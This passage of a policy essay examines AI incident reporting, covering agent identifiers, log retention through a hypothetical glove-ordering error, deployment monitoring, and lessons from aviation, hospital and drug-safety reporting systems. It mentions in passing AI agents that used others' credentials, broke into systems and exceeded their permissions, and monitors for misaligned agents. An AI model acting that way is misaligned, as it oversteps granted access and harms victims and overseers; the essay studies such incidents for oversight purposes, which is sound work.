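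Careless operators would be missing too. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to be offline, so it would have had little reason to register them for use on the web. Agents can also use someone else's credentials, as some of OpenAI's did, and a stolen signing key would lead investigators to the wrong operator. Identifiers would therefore work best for accidents involving companies that follow the rules, including cases like the police tip.

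Agent identifiers also raise a serious privacy objection. If a person's agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and learn that one person had asked about a cancer drug, a divorce lawyer and a new job. The agent could use a different identifier on each site, with only the issuer able to connect them. That would stop the websites from tracking people, but the issuer could still do so, and hackers or governments might target the issuer. Sites might also refuse visitors without identifiers, which would make anonymous browsing harder for everyone.

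The privacy objection is much weaker when a company is testing its own models. Trajectory's agents could have included an identifier in their requests without revealing anything about an individual. Requiring identifiers for tests that could reach the internet would be a more modest first step than requiring them for everyone's personal agent.

### The records behind one mistaken order

Tracing an agent to its operator is of limited use if the operator has no record of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what records companies should keep. It divides the possible causes of an incident into system factors, such as training or faulty software around the model; contextual factors, such as a misleading web page; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking a relevant instruction. The term "cognitive errors" describes what the agent did and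 does not assume that it thinks like a person.

News stories seldom contain enough detail to tell these causes apart, so public databases built from them lack the activity logs, system details and tool information an investigator would need. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. Companies would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request.

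*Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on attacks on agents, says companies should also record messages between agents, who delegated each task, whose permissions the agent was using, and what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. Like the October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies, the paper recommends tamper-resistant storage.

Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses two agents to buy supplies. One checks the stock and sends requests to the other, which orders from a supplier's website through the office manager's account. The clinics need 40 boxes of gloves. The supplier sells the boxes in packs of ten, but the second agent orders 40 packs, so 400 boxes arrive. The only unusual thing the supplier has seen is a large order from a regular customer.

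| Record | What it could reveal | Who is likely to hold it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the model's reasoning | Whether the instructions mentioned packs, and whether the model considered them | The clinics and the model's developer | Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days; some contracts allow no storage |
| Tool actions and the state of the website | What was in the basket, and whether the page showed the pack size | The clinics or the company hosting the agent; the supplier has the final order | Varies for agent logs; often years for the order |
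| Memory | Whether an old note described the gloves as single boxes | The clinics or the company hosting the agent | Possibly only until the agent changes the note |
| Hand-offs between agents | Whether the stock agent asked for "40 boxes" or just "40" | The clinics or the company hosting the agents | Varies |
| Model and software versions | Whether an update had changed how the agent read quantities | The developer and the company hosting the agent | Varies |

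The remedy depends on the cause. If the stock agent left out the unit, the clinics should change the format of its messages. If the purchasing agent relied on an old note, they should correct that agent's memory. If an update caused the error, the developer's other customers may be ordering too much as well.

Suppose that nobody questions the order until the bill arrives 45 days later. If the clinics had relied on a developer that keeps prompts for only 30 days, the prompts would be gone. The agent might also have corrected its note about pack sizes by then. An investigator who looked only at the current memory would find accurate information and could wrongly rule out the real cause. A history of changes to the memory therefore matters more than a copy of its latest contents.

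The surviving records might be hard to interpret. A log can show that the agent clicked on a certain part of a page without showing that the click confirmed an order, a problem *Beyond Predictable Paths* calls the "semantic gap". The supplier's records would name the office manager, even though the agent placed the order. Only a record of whose permissions the agent was using would show that the manager had not placed it personally.

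Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. They would also allow longer storage from the start for riskier uses, including agents that can buy things through a user's account. The clinics' agent would qualify. But developers cannot supply everything, because users may be the only ones who know which permissions they granted or how they set up their accounts. Under the "zero data retention" agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers in 2025, the developer normally kept no inputs or outputs. A full investigation might then be impossible unless the customer had kept its own copy.

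The EU's rules for high-risk systems, now deferred to December 2027 at the earliest, require logs to be kept for at least six months. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the rules do not specify that the logs must cover memory, tool use or delegation. An agent that buys gloves would not normally count as high-risk anyway. Six months can also be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its model's January break-in.

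Keeping full logs for years would put patients' privacy at risk, because the clinics' logs could contain patients' names and might be stolen. A sensible compromise would be to keep full logs for several months and, after that, only the records of versions, quantities, approvals and hand-offs. Investigators could still reconstruct most of the glove order, though they might never learn why the model had misread it.

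### Monitoring agents in everyday use

Stored logs help only if somebody has a reason to look at them, and monitoring is meant to provide that reason. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops in 2025 with people who monitor AI systems, and reviewed the research on monitoring. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release.

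The difficulties include high costs, a shortage of experts and logs scattered across different systems, according to a summary by the consultancy Iason. In the glove example, the clinics, the developer, the hosting company and the supplier could each have part of the evidence. Iason also mentions the difficulty of collecting reliable "ground truth", the correct answers used to check a system. Software can easily report that an agent ordered 40 packs, but it can't identify the order as a mistake unless somebody has recorded how many the clinics needed.

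A monitor also finds only what someone has set it to look for. *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes checks on whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly in consequential situations, such as accessing or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The glove order involves none of these, so such a monitor might have missed it.

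The clinics could add a rule that flags any order for more than twice the usual quantity. That would catch the order for 400 boxes but miss an order for 40 boxes in the wrong size. They could add a rule for sizes after that happened, but the next error might be in the delivery address. Comparing each order with the original stock request would catch more of these mistakes, if the request was right.

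OpenAI warns that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. A large AI company may have a security team on call to do that review. The clinics might leave it to the office manager, and if the manager is away, as Trajectory's was, the flag could go unread until the gloves arrive.

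## What aviation, hospitals and drug safety learned about reporting

Aviation regulators faced the problem of warnings not reaching the right people half a century before AI developers did. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

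The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Since April 1976 people have sent it more than 2.3 million reports of mistakes, hazards and near misses.

### How a pilot's mistake reaches NASA

The FAA pays for the ASRS, but NASA runs it, because the FAA expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. Anyone can file a report, including controllers, mechanics and flight attendants, but pilots filed about 69% of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026.

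FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens to a report:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A separate strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the names included.
3. For any other report, they contact the reporter if they have questions, then stamp the strip with the time and return it. NASA keeps no copy.
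4. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the account.
5. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can deal with it.

NASA also publishes selected reports in a searchable database. Its analysts are not allowed to work for the FAA or an airline, and the FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality.

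The returned strip can protect a pilot from punishment. Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies into restricted airspace. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report, but it may learn of the violation from radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified;
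- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA credits the reports with helping to shape the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical moments such as landing. It says they also contributed to collision-warning systems and to training in how crews work together. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, but admits that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". NASA runs the reporting system and made these claims in an anniversary newsletter, so they are not neutral evidence.

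The system is at least cheap to run. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each of the 126,000 expected reports. Airlines forward about 85% of these reports from their own reporting systems, so many reporters have already told their employer.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that years of warnings had preceded the collision. Its chair, Homendy (2026), presented its analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

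Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport through one voluntary programme between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year. An automated system recorded far more, with an average of 390 occasions a month when a helicopter and an aeroplane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

That is 260 times as many events as the pilots reported, but many were probably routine, because controllers regularly let helicopter pilots judge their own distance from other aircraft by sight, with no fixed minimum. By a stricter measure, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month. That is about 67 times a year, still nearly four times the number of pilot reports in that programme.

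More reports might not have prevented the collision, because people had already identified the danger. After a near-collision in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used such "hotspots" only for ground movements. The FAA's automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none as a near midair collision.

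Controllers told the NTSB that they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting system. Other FAA staff feared retaliation, and some spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. So confidential reporting had not removed the fear of challenging managers directly.

### How much hospitals and doctors miss

Measuring what a reporting system misses requires a separate count of the harm. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice for hospitals. It identified harm among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and then checked whether the hospitals had recorded the same events. It published the results in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025).

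| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems checked | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Harm events captured | 14% | 35% |
| Harm events missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None given | 16% |

In the second study, hospitals captured 94 of 266 harm events at 154 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They found 54% of those 94 by reviewing medical records and 40% through live patient monitoring, whereas the 2012 study had looked only at incident reporting. The second study therefore does not show that staff had become much better at reporting.

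Both studies found that staff often did not see events as reportable or as harm. In the first, hospital administrators said staff had not considered 61% of all harm events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time. In the second, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than temporary ones.

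Reporting of drug side effects is even less complete. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared side effects detected in hospitals and general practices with those reported to official systems. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the 43 estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

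A regulator can't correct for this by multiplying the number of reports unless it knows its own under-reporting rate. At the median rate, each report stands for about 17 detected side effects, but it stands for fewer than six if 82% go unreported and for 50 if 98% do. Rates also vary between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

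A low reporting rate also makes trends unreliable. The number of serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. If doctors had reported 6% of serious reactions at the start and 15.6% at the end, the change in reporting alone would explain the increase.

Some systems do far better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Bird strikes are sudden and often leave remains or damage, and pilots have little reason to hide them. Several groups of people can also report them, and the FAA's records draw on at least 11 systems. An AI agent's break-in can likewise leave traces with the victim, the developer and a hosting company, so more reporting channels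 should help. They would do little for job applicants whom software wrongly rejects, because there may be nobody who knows about the error.

### Estimating the cases on neither list

When nobody can count the harm independently, the ecologists' method for counting animals can again give an estimate from two overlapping lists. Suppose journalists list 60 AI incidents from one year and developers list 50, with 15 on both lists. The developers have listed a quarter of the journalists' incidents, so if they have also listed a quarter of all incidents, the total is:

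N = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

| | On the developers' list | Not on the developers' list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the journalists' list | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Not on the journalists' list | 35 | 105 (estimated) | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The two lists contain 95 different incidents, so an estimated 105 are on neither. Because the overlap is small, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 127 to 273 for the total, which is estimated at 200.

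The calculation depends on every incident having some chance of entering each list. Suppose another 300 harms could not enter either list, because the victims never learned that AI was involved and the companies kept no logs. The true total is now 500, but the counts of 60, 50 and 15 have not changed, so the estimate is still 200. A reader would think the lists held nearly half of all incidents, when they held 19%. The confidence interval does not include this error, because it accounts only for random variation.

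The estimate can also be too high. If journalists mostly covered chatbots and developers mostly disclosed failures in testing, the lists might share only five incidents, and the formula would give 600. A third list could help reveal this kind of mismatch, but not harms that no list can capture.

The hospital inspectors avoided the problem by starting with a sample of patients instead of a list of reports. An auditor could similarly draw a random sample of AI agents' sessions from a developer's internal records and examine each one closely. The sample would probably miss rare break-ins, as Anthropic's test runs showed, but it could give a fair estimate of how often agents exceed their permissions in small ways. It would also miss sessions that nobody logged.

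### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on how to improve reporting by developers of the most advanced models. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
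4. require more reliable ways of tracing agents;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from certain legal consequences if they report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

Wei and Heim give reason to doubt that one system could do all this. They compared reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides. They looked at who reports and to whom, which events and near misses the system covers, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, what happens after a report and what the system is for. A system can help an industry learn or help officials hold companies responsible, but few do both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. In aviation alone, the FAA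 has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of employees.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) also propose combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and a channel for the public, all using common standards. They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

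### Near misses and internal use

The flight that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 is a strong argument for reporting near misses, because it had no victims, yet an account of it could have warned other pilots. But reporting to the ASRS is voluntary, and GovAI wants reporting of near misses to be compulsory. Hospitals have not always complied with compulsory reporting, even when patients were harmed. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they captured in the 2025 study, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. That is a small sample, but compliance could easily be worse for near misses inside an AI company, because they leave no victim to complain.

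A precise trigger for reporting would help, since hospital staff often decided that an event did not count. After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of close encounters and publish a database of them. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever an agent uses credentials that nobody gave it or reaches a network outside its test environment, whether or not the company considers the event significant.

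Nuclear power offers a precedent for covering internal use. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for power plants, facilities that handle nuclear fuel, and research reactors. A research reactor may have no customers, but its operators can still learn something that matters to others. The same is true of the developers of an unreleased AI model. The EU's AI Act may exempt such models from reporting, but this precedent weakens the case for doing so.

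### Who investigates

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only on terms it had agreed with OpenAI. The NTSB has a mandate from Congress, so it could examine the FAA's decisions as well as the actions of the two crews. At its hearing, it separated FAA managers from their subordinates because it was concerned that the managers were influencing the answers. Even so, the FAA never provided the criteria behind its 2018 decision to downgrade the control tower, despite several requests from the NTSB. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent investigation agency for AI, and the aviation record supports giving it legal powers.

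METR's own proposal focuses on why a model misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how those parts influenced the behaviour.

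The NTSB had to use simulations to work out how the airliner's crew might have been warned sooner. In one, a different warning system gave its first alert 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds for the actual system. AI investigators have an advantage because they can run the same model again many times, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But retraining a large model is expensive, and the developer owns the data. Without a legal power to demand access, investigators could carry out METR's most informative experiments only if the developer agreed.

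### Tracing agents and keeping records

Before the Washington collision, helicopters had often set off collision warnings in airliners, but the helicopter operators were largely unaware. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters were involved. The NTSB found that the other aircraft can be hard to identify months after a warning, and recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved while the data still exists. This supports GovAI's recommendations on tracing agents and preserving data. It also suggests adding a duty to notify, because an agent identifier is useful only if somebody contacts the operator before it deletes its logs.

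Having to record a decision can also change how people make it. Until 2023, the Washington tower's supervisors had to log when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and aeroplanes. The NTSB concluded that dropping this rule made a supervisor less likely to think about the risk. AI developers could require staff to record their reasons whenever they let a test continue after an alert. Under such a rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to write down why they thought it was safe to continue on 27 June, and the July responders could have read their reasons.

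### What a safe harbour could protect

The FAA's waiver works partly because it protects pilots from having their licences suspended. AI researchers have no licence that a regulator could suspend. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit from their employer, and the FAA's waiver covers neither. NASA's reporting system for railways is a closer model because agreements between railway companies and their regulator can also protect workers from punishment by their employer. AI developers could sign similar agreements.

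GovAI's recommendation is aimed at companies, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Private lawsuits are a large part of what AI companies fear, so waiving government fines would leave much of their reluctance to report. Waiving all liability would remove that reluctance, but people harmed by an agent could lose their compensation.

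A better compromise would be to stop anyone from using the report itself as evidence while leaving them free to sue over the event. The FAA similarly refuses to use a pilot's report but acts on evidence from elsewhere. It also makes protection conditional on the pilot reporting within 10 days of when they should have known about a violation, which would be worth copying. A developer that failed to monitor its agents could not claim protection by saying it had only just found an old incident.

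Some of the FAA's other conditions would need changing. A five-year limit on previous violations makes sense for a pilot who rarely breaks a rule, but a large AI developer might lose its protection after one incident and have less reason to report the next. The exclusion of accidents should probably stay, because a safe harbour for serious injuries to outsiders would be hard to justify when even the aviation system sends such cases to investigators with the names attached.

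Anonymity would be much weaker in AI than in aviation. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026, so a report without names could have come from almost any of these pilots. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so if a report described an unusual test or training method, competitors could often guess which company it came from, even after an analyst removed every name.

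### Making sure somebody acts

GovAI's last recommendation has the strongest support from the older systems. The FAA had enough information to recognise the danger in Washington, and hospitals often did little about the harm they captured. In the 2025 study, inspectors could tell whether the hospital had investigated for 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and only 11 of those led to improvements. NASA can alert the organisation responsible for a hazard, but that organisation decides what to do about it.

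Sharing the lessons will be harder for AI developers than for airlines. Airlines can warn each other about a confusing approach to an airport without revealing commercial secrets, and every airline that flies there can use the warning. A useful warning about an AI agent may have to include which training method encouraged it to break rules, and that information could help a rival build a better model. An intermediary, like NASA in aviation, could publish the general lesson and give the technical details only to officials, but other developers may need some of those details to prevent the same failure.

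Having so few developers does make follow-up easier. A regulator could ask each one what it changed after a serious incident, then have independent testers run the new model under the conditions in which the old one failed.
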